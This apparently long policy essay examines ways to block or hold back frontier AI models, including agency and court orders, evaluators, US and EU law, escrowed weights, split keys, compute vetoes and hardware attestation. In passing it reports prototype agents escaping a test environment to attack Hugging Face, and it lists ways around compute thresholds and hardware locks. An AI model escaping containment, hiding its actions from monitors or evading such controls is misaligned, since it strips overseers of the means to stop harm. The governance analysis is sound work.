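The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To guard against overreach, legislators could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. In the running example, the partner's power-grid test alone would then not be enough for a block. The partner would need the independent evaluator to reach the same conclusion, or would have to show that the developer had given the evaluator too little time or access.

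The evaluator has no authority to stop a model, but this safeguard gives it considerable power because a block on grounds of risk depends on its finding unless the developer admits the danger. The safeguard protects developers from arbitrary orders but also gives them a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Without random assignment, the safeguard would favor developers too much.

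### When a judge decides

Under the October letter, evaluators would report serious risks to California's attorney general. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), the attorney general could seek a court order after finding an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The order could halt a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. This is broader than the June framework, whose remedies cover only deployment, and it could have covered a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Five days later, OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter, in which it supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block a model.

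A court is slower than an agency and knows less about AI, but it has no stake in the dispute. This matters because ARI describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. In an emergency, though, the harm may happen before a judge rules. ARI's proposal is therefore better for the worst cases, because officials act at once and then have 72 hours to ask a court for an extension. To grant it, the court must find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

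ARI would also require each developer's safety framework to include conditions for stopping. If the parties disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model should halt until they resolve the dispute. So waiting is the default for ordinary disputes too, which would favour the partner in the running example.

### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would do the evaluation and could recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

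Khan grants that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public. She thinks disclosure and the threat of lawsuits are workable for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. The missed-deadline rule adds to the problem, since the evaluation binds developers least when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. Even then, the developer in the running example could release its model, but the partner would at least have a published finding to show to a court, to customers or to Congress.

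### The two bills

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier. If the verifier judged that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend development, internal use or deployment. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

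Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. However, the bill's trigger may be wider than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in specified ways. It calls the risk "imminent" if it is "present or impending". A model on sale today that could help someone cause such harm arguably already presents that risk. A developer facing a stop would argue for the narrower reading, and a court would probably have to decide.

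Lieu's bill wouldn't help in the running example, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident, such as a model causing ten deaths or concealing its actions from a monitoring system. The bill excludes what happens in structured testing, so the partner's test results wouldn't count. A company could also argue that this exclusion covers a real attack made during a test, such as the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, even though those agents had left the controlled environment by then.

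Both bills rely on daily fines, of up to $10 million per violation under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million for defying an order under Lieu's bill. Anthropic's commitments for compute and other purchases over the next twelve months come to about $191 million a day, so one $10 million daily fine would add about 5%. A company that expected a release to earn far more than the fines might pay them. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which an executive can't treat as a business expense.

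Neither bill had got far by the autumn of 2026. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day Lieu introduced his bill, H.R. 9917. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the Trahan-Obernolte bill after its referral to committee that day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Separate talks among senators about a power to block unsafe models stalled when Congress left for the elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what they will do about AI.

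### Audits in the states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require outside audits. Legislators removed that requirement shortly before passing the bill in September 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out that, without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up. Newsom's September 2026 order gave a working group two months to suggest stronger rules. The evaluators in Anthropic's letter would need new legislation.

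Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent audit of whether a developer keeps its own safety commitments. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* calls it the first such requirement in the country. The audit can reveal that a developer broke its commitments, but it doesn't stop the developer from releasing a model.

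The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as its framework. Khan objects to OpenAI's similar plan because there may be no effective rules for several years if Congress overrides the state laws before CAISI has working tests.

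### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has power over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

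Although this is called a "request", a provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are better suited to withdrawing a model than to settling a thirty-day dispute over a release. Before it requests a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It must also hear the provider before fining it. The Act sets no timetable for a decision. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased prototype is beyond the Commission's reach. A developer could also leave the European market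 and keep its model running everywhere else, though for most large companies that would cost far more than obeying.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

A contract that takes effect only when enough laboratories have signed would keep the first signatory from being bound alone, but it would also be an agreement between competitors. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its benefits, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such a deal.

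Good motives are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A neutral supervisor doesn't remove the problem if each company signs with the supervisor only because the others do. Shared safety standards are easier to defend, because courts usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A rule that companies must test whether a model can help make bioweapons before releasing it is much more likely to be upheld than a cap on how capable next year's models may be.

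On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed, and similar public statements don't prove that, since each leader may have decided independently. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, which is part of what Amodei was doing. The claim would be much stronger if the companies had signed a contract setting a common limit.

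Congress could reduce the antitrust danger. A June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI security. Companies would have to tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission which risk they meant to address and how far a proposed restriction would go. The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so customers could still sue and the company would have to raise it in court. A government-imposed limit is safer for companies because obeying a law isn't an agreement with a rival.

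### A common limit, and who would measure it

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words or word fragments, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next word or fragment. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no company's model may fall below.

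Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and developers can track it throughout training. It also tends to improve smoothly as they add compute, so a company could anticipate reaching the limit. But the score depends heavily on the text. A model trained on the test passage will predict it unusually well, so the test needs fresh text that the developer hasn't seen. Models also divide words into fragments differently, which makes raw scores hard to compare unless the measurer converts them to a common unit, such as bits per character.

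Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and can even make them worse. Whoever measures perplexity would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which developers seldom release. A limit based on perplexity alone would push companies to focus on later training, so any workable scheme also needs other measures.

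A perplexity test needs somebody to choose the text, keep it secret and make sure that the developer submits its real model. Companies have too much at stake to trust each other's figures, and none will hand an unreleased model to a rival. A neutral body could run the test in a secure enclave and tell the other companies only whether the model had passed. Antitrust authorities dislike competitors exchanging commercial secrets, and this arrangement would also limit that. A perplexity test is therefore easier than most to run without taking custody of the model. The body would still know nothing about a model that the developer never submitted, and somebody with legal authority would have to set the limit.

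### Powers that nobody uses

Bank supervision, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, began with an agreement among banks, not a statute. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with each other, examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. A frontier developer that leaves a voluntary scheme loses nothing comparable unless customers, insurers or cloud providers insist on membership.

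Modern bank supervisors have much stronger powers, backed by law. They can question a bank, then warn it, then issue an order, and finally withdraw its licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that supervisors use the lower steps constantly but very rarely withdraw a licence.

Credit Suisse shows how this can fail. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never closed the bank. In March 2023 Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend, and its rival UBS took it over. FINMA afterwards asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. It may have been too reluctant to act, but it also lacked a strong measure short of closure. Closing a bank of that size might have caused the panic FINMA wanted to prevent, so waiting looked reasonable each time.

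An overseer of frontier AI would face the same temptation. Once hospitals and banks depend on a model, withdrawing it does immediate, visible harm, while the danger of leaving it in place is uncertain. Anthropic told Newsom that pulling a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations, and that systems should respond to a problem where it occurs, by disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. CNA reports that the company opposes a requirement to build kill switches for entire models. According to Stanciuc and Infobae, it accepts that every frontier company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but objects to a law that covers only that. Lieu's bill lists several intermediate steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to an earlier version. An overseer is more likely to use a power that removes one feature from hospitals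 for a week than one that removes the whole model.

Deadlines for the overseer would also help. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier 72 hours to refer a dangerous model, but its sponsors' summary mentions no deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to respond. Requiring a written answer with reasons within a week would make it much harder for the Secretary to ignore a warning.

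## Holding weights, keys, chips or data

A fine or a court order gives the developer a reason to obey, but the developer can still run its model. Custody could take that ability away. If the neutral body in the running example holds something the model can't run without, the developer can't run the model after the body's veto on the thirtieth day. Few assets give the body that much control, because weights and data are easy to copy and the developer can rent chips from somebody else.

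### Weights in escrow

Escrow means leaving an asset with a third party, who releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Several companies already sell this service for AI models. *What is AI escrow*, by the vendor Codekeeper, describes three parties: the developer, a customer that depends on its system, and an escrow agent. The developer deposits its weights, training data and prompts with the agent. According to ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI*, the agent releases them to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or seriously breaches the contract. The customer can then keep the system running, but it doesn't take over the developer's property.

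Ordinary escrow would not stop the release in the running example, because the developer deposits a copy and keeps the original. The deposit would still help a little, since the neutral body could test its copy and later check that the developer had released the same model. But it gives thieves a second target. If they have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a separate 2% chance of stealing them from the neutral body, the deposit nearly doubles the yearly risk of theft, to just under 4%.

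A custodian of the weights can't block a release unless it holds the only usable copy. The developer needs the weights every day to test and improve the model, and an inspector can't prove that no engineer has kept a backup.

Nobody can take custody of weights that are already public. Even an industry letter in favour of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), acknowledges that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that host models as the place where oversight happens in practice. A platform can reject or remove a model, but people also upload modified versions, which don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

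### Locking a model during training

Since a custodian can't collect every copy of a model's weights, some researchers want to make the copies useless from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called model locking, in which the chips that train the model encrypt its weights before any part of them leaves the chip. The developer can train and test the model on authorised chips, but the weights are unusable anywhere else until a third party supplies the decryption key. That third party might be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

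The custodian in this design holds only a key. By withholding it, the custodian can prevent the developer from publishing usable weights or moving the model to ordinary chips, and a thief who copies the files can't run the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian can't prevent the developer from misusing the model internally. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was running inside OpenAI, so a lock that permitted internal testing would probably not have stopped it.

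Customers of a hosted model send questions to the developer's chips and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights. A developer with enough chips authorised for testing could therefore quietly start serving the public from them. To prevent this, a designer would have to restrict what those chips can do, for instance by capping the number of answers they give each day. The cap would need to be high enough for thorough testing but far too low for a commercial service.

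Model locking is still a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate it as difficult because manufacturers would have to adapt their chips, and they cite an estimate that it needs one to five years of research. Laws would also have to restrict high-risk training to chips that have the lock, or developers could train on chips without it.

Software can lock a model too. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the owner scrambles the weights so that one layer has to apply a correction. The owner splits the correction into two factors, builds one into the weights and gives the other only to authorised users. Without the second factor, the model can't complete the calculation. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents locks of this general kind as a second layer of defence that keeps the model from working properly even if someone breaks the protected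 hardware around it. Both methods are meant to protect owners from their users. A neutral body could hold the master key instead, but the developer would still have the original, unscrambled model.

Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes the nearest thing to a working example, a demonstration in which the institute and the start-up Mithril Security let a custodian lend a model to an untrusted borrower. The borrower ran the model on its own machines but couldn't read the weights, while the custodian could see how much computing the borrower used and could switch the model off. The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, and its makers warned that it was not necessarily deployable because of poor performance and known attacks on the hardware. It also assumed that the custodian already had the model, so the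 developer of a frontier model would have to borrow its own model from the custodian.

### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the only key to a model can lose it, sell it or misuse it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7 and a second number, chosen at random, is 5. Each share is the value of the line 7 + 5*x* at a different *x*, reduced to its remainder after dividing by 11 (modulo 11). At *x* = 1 the line gives 12, which leaves 1. At *x* = 2 it gives 17, which leaves 6, and at *x* = 3 it gives 22, which leaves 0. The developer receives the share 1, the government partner 6 and the neutral body 0, and everybody knows which *x* belongs to whom.

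Any two of them can recover the key, because two points determine a line. The developer and the partner see that the line rises by 5 between their points. They subtract 5 from the developer's value to get the key, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The neutral body can't do this alone, because for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is exactly one line through its point. For example, the line 4 + 6*x* also gives 0 at *x* = 3, so the body can't rule out 4 as the key. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the key is impractical.

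To require all three shares, the parties would replace the line with a curve that has an *x*² term, because determining such a curve takes three points. Shamir also suggested giving important people more than one share, which allows a third arrangement.

| Shares needed | Who can unlock the model | What the neutral body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | Any two parties | Break a tie, but neither release nor block alone |
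| Three of three | All three together | Veto, as can each of the others |
| Three of four, with two held by the developer | The developer and either of the others | Break a tie, but only for a release the developer wants |

If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, the partner and the neutral body could together unlock the model against the developer's wishes. If they had the encrypted weights, they could then publish the model or run it themselves, which a casting vote over a release would not allow. The developer could prevent this by keeping the encrypted weights to itself. Giving the developer two of four shares is safer, because the other two parties could not rebuild the key even if they obtained the weights.

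If every share of a key is required, losing one share locks everyone out. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptography experts, held an online election in which three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and all three shares were needed to read the result. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It decided to vote again, this time requiring only two of the three shares. An association can repeat an election in a few weeks, but a developer that loses the key to its only copy of a model has to train the model again.

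Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others. If the model needs all three shares, the chance that it becomes unusable that year is 14%, compared with 0.7% if it needs only two. However, needing only two gives less protection against a developer that wants to cheat, because the developer already has one share and must steal or extort only one more. If it has a 5% chance of getting each of the other two shares, again independently, it succeeds 9.75% of the time when it needs one of them and 0.25% of the time when it needs both.

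The parties can keep all three vetoes and still reduce the risk of loss if each divides its own share among three of its staff, any two of whom can rebuild it. If each person has the same 5% chance of losing their piece, the model has a 2.2% chance of becoming unusable. The holders can also replace all the shares periodically without changing the key, so that shares stolen before a replacement can't be combined with shares stolen after it.

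Splitting the key doesn't help if any one party has had access to the whole key. A developer that generates the key and hands out the shares can keep a copy, so protected hardware or a joint procedure should generate it. If the holders combine their shares on an ordinary computer for the first release, the developer can save the key and use it without asking them again. In Shamir's example, a machine for signing company cheques rebuilds the key for each signature and then destroys it. A neutral body that wants to be able to withdraw consent needs similar hardware, which unlocks the model for a limited period and then erases the key.

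### Votes and vetoes over training runs

A custodian could also control the chips and stop a dangerous model from being trained. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, or giving it to a third party. The parties would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on how large amounts of compute are used. Modified chips would run a job only after every required party had cryptographically signed it. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold these rights. They compare the arrangement to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open.

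Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought it might be justified only in extreme scenarios. Their main worry was that shared control, while making it harder for one reckless developer to act alone, could also give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. They pointed out that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked desirable projects, including some that served the aims behind the vetoes. Shamir had warned in 1979 that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. Veto-holders also need detailed information about a planned run to judge it, and some of that information may be a trade secret.

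Researchers have since refined the components of such a system, but nobody has built a complete one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found no prototype of multiparty control over training. The open questions include who selects the signatories, how to manage their keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The last question is again about the default outcome, because if a chip requires every signature, silence has the same effect as refusal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, also lists how to enforce shared, blockchain-based control over training as an open research question.

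One of the more detailed designs controls the connections between chips, since frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a small security processor beside each chip that encrypts everything the chip sends. Before the chips can communicate, each security processor must get permission from an outside authority, along with the keys of the chips it wants to reach. If the authority refused, the cluster could not form. The paper roughly estimates that encrypting traffic on the fast links between NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, would take about 3% of each chip's computing power. Other proposals, such as Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), build the approval check into the chip itself.

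Permission could come with a time limit, so that the neutral body could also stop a run halfway. The developer would still have the last checkpoint, though, and could continue from it on chips the body doesn't control. It could also plan to avoid the switch from the start. Any such system would need a threshold, because nobody wants to vote on every small job. Ansari lists four known ways around compute thresholds:

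- fine-tuning an existing model, which takes less compute than training a new one
- transferring abilities from a larger model
- enlarging a model after training it below the threshold
- using more compute when the model runs, and less when it trains

Control over training also does not guarantee control over the finished model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines shared ownership of AI, observes that when several parties pool their chips but one keeps the finished weights, they share the effort but not the power. A neutral body that controlled only the training chips would likewise lose its power once training ended, unless it also controlled the chips that run the model.

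### Cloud providers as holders of the off switch

Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account, limit the number of chips it gets or refuse to run a particular model. Ansari rates these controls as deployable now.

A provider controls only its own data centres. A developer with its own chips can keep running its models without the provider, and one that rents can move to a competitor or to another country. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Finding tens of thousands of available chips may be harder, so suspension would delay a large commercial service much longer than a small one. The neutral body could extend the delay by getting several large providers to agree to honour the same order, though such an agreement should come from a law or a regulator, because competitors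 who jointly refuse to serve a customer risk an antitrust suit.

A provider also has a commercial reason not to use the switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that the profit motive leads providers to grant too much access, and they would prefer regulators to make the decisions and providers to carry them out. The motive is particularly strong when one developer accounts for much of a provider's sales, or when the provider owns shares in it, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. A provider could also misuse the switch against a competitor. Google develops its own frontier models, so if it had discretion to suspend a rival on safety grounds, the rival could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

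The neutral body should therefore decide, and the provider should be required to act on its written order within a fixed number of hours. The contract between provider and developer has to allow this, or the developer could sue the provider for obeying. Sastry and colleagues suggest that providers could also make large deployments conditional on audit results. The developer would then get its chips only after an auditor had reported.

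Providers have limited knowledge of their customers' work. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Providers can see even less when encryption hides a customer's data from them. A provider can always cut the power, but it may need someone else to identify which job to stop.

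### Withholding data

Holding data gives a third party less power than holding weights, keys or chips. A custodian of hospital records, or of laboratory results about dangerous viruses, can stop a developer from training on them, which may keep a model from learning something that isn't available elsewhere. But it can rarely stop a whole training run, because frontier models learn mainly from text and code that the developer already has or can easily collect.

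A custodian that hands over a copy of its data loses control of it, since the developer can make more copies. It can avoid this through federated training, in which the data stays on the custodian's own computers. Each site trains the model on its own records and sends back only the updated weights. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system of this kind at three laboratories. Each custodian can withdraw before the next round. The weights may still reveal something about the data, so the paper recommends a check before anyone shares a model, its results or its outputs.

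Withholding the data after training has almost no effect on the model, which runs without it. Only deleting the model would undo what it has learned, and regulators have occasionally ordered this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The commission could do so because it had legal power over the company. A custodian of the pictures could not have forced the deletion by refusing further access.

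Secret test questions remain useful after training. If the neutral body keeps them to itself, the developer can't train the model to pass, and can't honestly claim a pass that the body hasn't confirmed. But withholding the test blocks a release only if a contract, a licence or a lock on the weights makes passing it a condition. Otherwise, the developer can release the model untested.

Because the questions are secret, the body could also write an unreasonably hard test, or change the questions after seeing the answers, and the developer would have trouble proving it. To guard against changes, the body can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and the pass mark before the test begins. A reviewer whom both sides trust can later read the questions and check that they match the fingerprint. Each use of a question also risks exposing it to the developer, which would make it less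 useful in later tests. With 1,000 questions and 100 in each test, the body can run ten tests before it has to reuse questions or write more, and a dispute with several retests could use up most of the 1,000.

### What the hardware could do in 2026

Most of these schemes depend on confidential computing, the technology behind the secure enclaves that could keep the partner's power-grid test secret. For custody, its most important function is releasing a key to a machine only after verifying the machine's identity.

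NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how the company says this works:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the hardware and software allowed to open them.
2. The operator starts a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) from software that the owner has approved.
3. A verifier sends the machine a new random number. The machine replies with evidence about its processors and software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
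4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy.
5. If they match, a key service sends the key to the machine, which opens the weights in protected memory.

The key service does not release the key if anything doesn't match. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the weights must stay encrypted whenever they are outside the protected machine. These documents describe how a vendor's design should behave and are not independent tests of whether it does.

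In NVIDIA's version, the model's owner sets the policy, because the system is meant to protect developers who run their models on other people's computers. A neutral body could run the key service instead and add its own approval to the policy's requirements. But the developer has the weights before it encrypts them, so the body would have a veto only if encryption starts during training.

Protection for training lags behind protection for finished models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer customers' questions. They list its use in training as future work and describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations,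 but reporting that the technology is immature doesn't obviously serve their interests.

Scale has been one obstacle. In 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said the H100's confidential mode protected one chip at a time, while NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation might also encrypt the links between chips. Ansari, relying on 2025 sources, still cited the single-chip limit as a reason the technology suited small checks better than whole training runs.

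The more basic obstacle is that the chips may be in the developer's own data centre. Cloud customers use confidential computing mainly to protect themselves from software attacks and curious administrators. A neutral body would have to defend a key against a company that has physical access to the chips, employs excellent engineers and could earn billions from breaking their protections. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, one of the best-known protected environments, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than rely on being unbreakable. A neutral body would therefore need inspectors to visit the chips regularly, and the developer would have to face a penalty if they found a broken seal.

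Gekker and colleagues describe a stronger device called a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant box that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them. The box would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, so an attacker would have far less to exploit. They suggest keeping the loss of performance below 10%. The full module is probably several years from production, and it would have to contain something close to a complete AI chip, which is much harder to protect than the simple processors in today's secure key-storage devices.

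Even a perfectly secure box would let out the model's answers. Someone who collects enough of them can train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, and the custodian holds no key to that second model. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. Limiting the number and detail of answers would slow distillation but also make the model less useful.

In today's protected hardware, the manufacturer by default generates, holds and replaces the keys that prove a device is genuine. A neutral body that relied on such chips would therefore have to trust the manufacturer as well as its own staff. A manufacturer that sells to the developer is no more neutral than a cloud provider.

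### Theft, coercion and liability

A custodian that holds a model's weights can create the danger it was meant to prevent if thieves steal them. Gekker and colleagues note that someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively little further training and keep its abilities. This is a strong reason for custodians to hold key shares rather than copies of the weights, since a thief who stole one share would still need other shares and the encrypted files. Off switches also attract attackers. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or a misaligned AI system, could use remote controls on chips to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure.

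People may be easier to attack than hardware. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies periodically check employees with sensitive access for financial trouble, foreign contacts and other signs that someone could bribe or threaten them. A neutral body's staff need the same checks, since one of them might be able to unlock a model worth billions. If the body divides its share among several employees in different places, no single person can give it up. A compulsory delay of a day or two between the decision and the release of the key would give a threatened employee time to raise the alarm.

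A government can use the law to coerce a custodian. Suppose any two of three shares unlock the model, and the government partner holds one. If the neutral body is based in that government's territory, a court order or emergency law could force it to surrender its share, giving the partner enough to open the model. Where the developer holds two of four shares, the partner would still need the developer, but it could block every release by ordering the body not to cooperate. Keeping the body's share under a different legal system, or dividing it between several, would make the body safer. The agreement should at least require the body to tell the other parties about any such demand, where the law allows.

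Custody also exposes the body to lawsuits. If it loses a key to a model that earns $10 million a day and the developer needs 30 days to recover, the lost sales come to $300 million, far more than a small nonprofit could pay. Escrow contracts usually limit this risk. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a standard template, includes sections on limiting liability and on indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. The same protections could apply to frontier AI, though a template for depositing source code isn't much of a guide to it. The developer and the partner could agree not to sue over decisions the body makes in good faith, while leaving it liable, up to an insured amount, for careless handling of keys.

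The protection from liability has to cover refusals as well as approvals. If the body wrongly blocks a release, the developer knows who cost it money. Someone harmed by a model that the body wrongly approved may never learn that it was involved, and would probably sue the developer first. A body that is liable for both kinds of mistake will therefore face more lawsuits for blocking, which gives it a financial reason to hand over the key.

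## Breaking a deadlock between states

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to start no training run above a certain size unless both consent, and a dispute arises between them. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both accept its jurisdiction. The Security Council can't force either to obey a ruling, because each has a veto there, so the losing state will comply only if complying serves it better than the alternatives.

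Each state also has reason to suspect the other of hidden AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find and many small ones can increasingly train a model together. They judged that most verification methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. The British think tank Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept third-party access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The designs that follow therefore assume that governments are far more worried about AI than they are today.

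### Rules that expire

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the agreement into flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the security processors that could also control the connections between chips. In the basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and the manufacturer stores each approver's public key in the processor. The processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. A rule might block training above a set amount of compute unless the model passes certain safety checks.

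Each update expires after perhaps three months, as measured by the processor's own clock. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the chip locks. This prevents a state from keeping old, looser rules by never installing the new ones.

Expiry also means that if the approvers can't agree on the next update, every governed chip stops, including those that run models for hospitals. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock could cause this deliberately by refusing to sign, which would disable its rivals' chips but not its own.

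Under unanimity, the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can become, even when nobody is cheating. Adding approvers makes the rules harder to abuse, but also makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a risk the others don't.

### Who can hold the others to ransom

Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to keep a disagreement from shutting everything down. Each changes who can extract concessions from whom.

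| Rule | What happens if the approvers disagree | Who can hold the others to ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must sign, with no extension | The chips lock | Any approver |
| One approver can extend the current rules | The current rules continue if anyone wants them to | Nobody can threaten a shutdown, but any approver can secretly keep old rules alive |
| A majority can extend them | The current rules continue if a majority agrees | Any group large enough to prevent a majority |
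| New rules need *k* of *n* votes | A large enough coalition decides for everyone | That coalition, against a state with too few votes to block it |
| The chips fall back to a restrictive baseline | Frontier research stops, but ordinary uses continue | An approver that needs frontier research less than the others do |
| Rules can only loosen | The existing restrictions stay | Any approver whose signature a relaxation needs |

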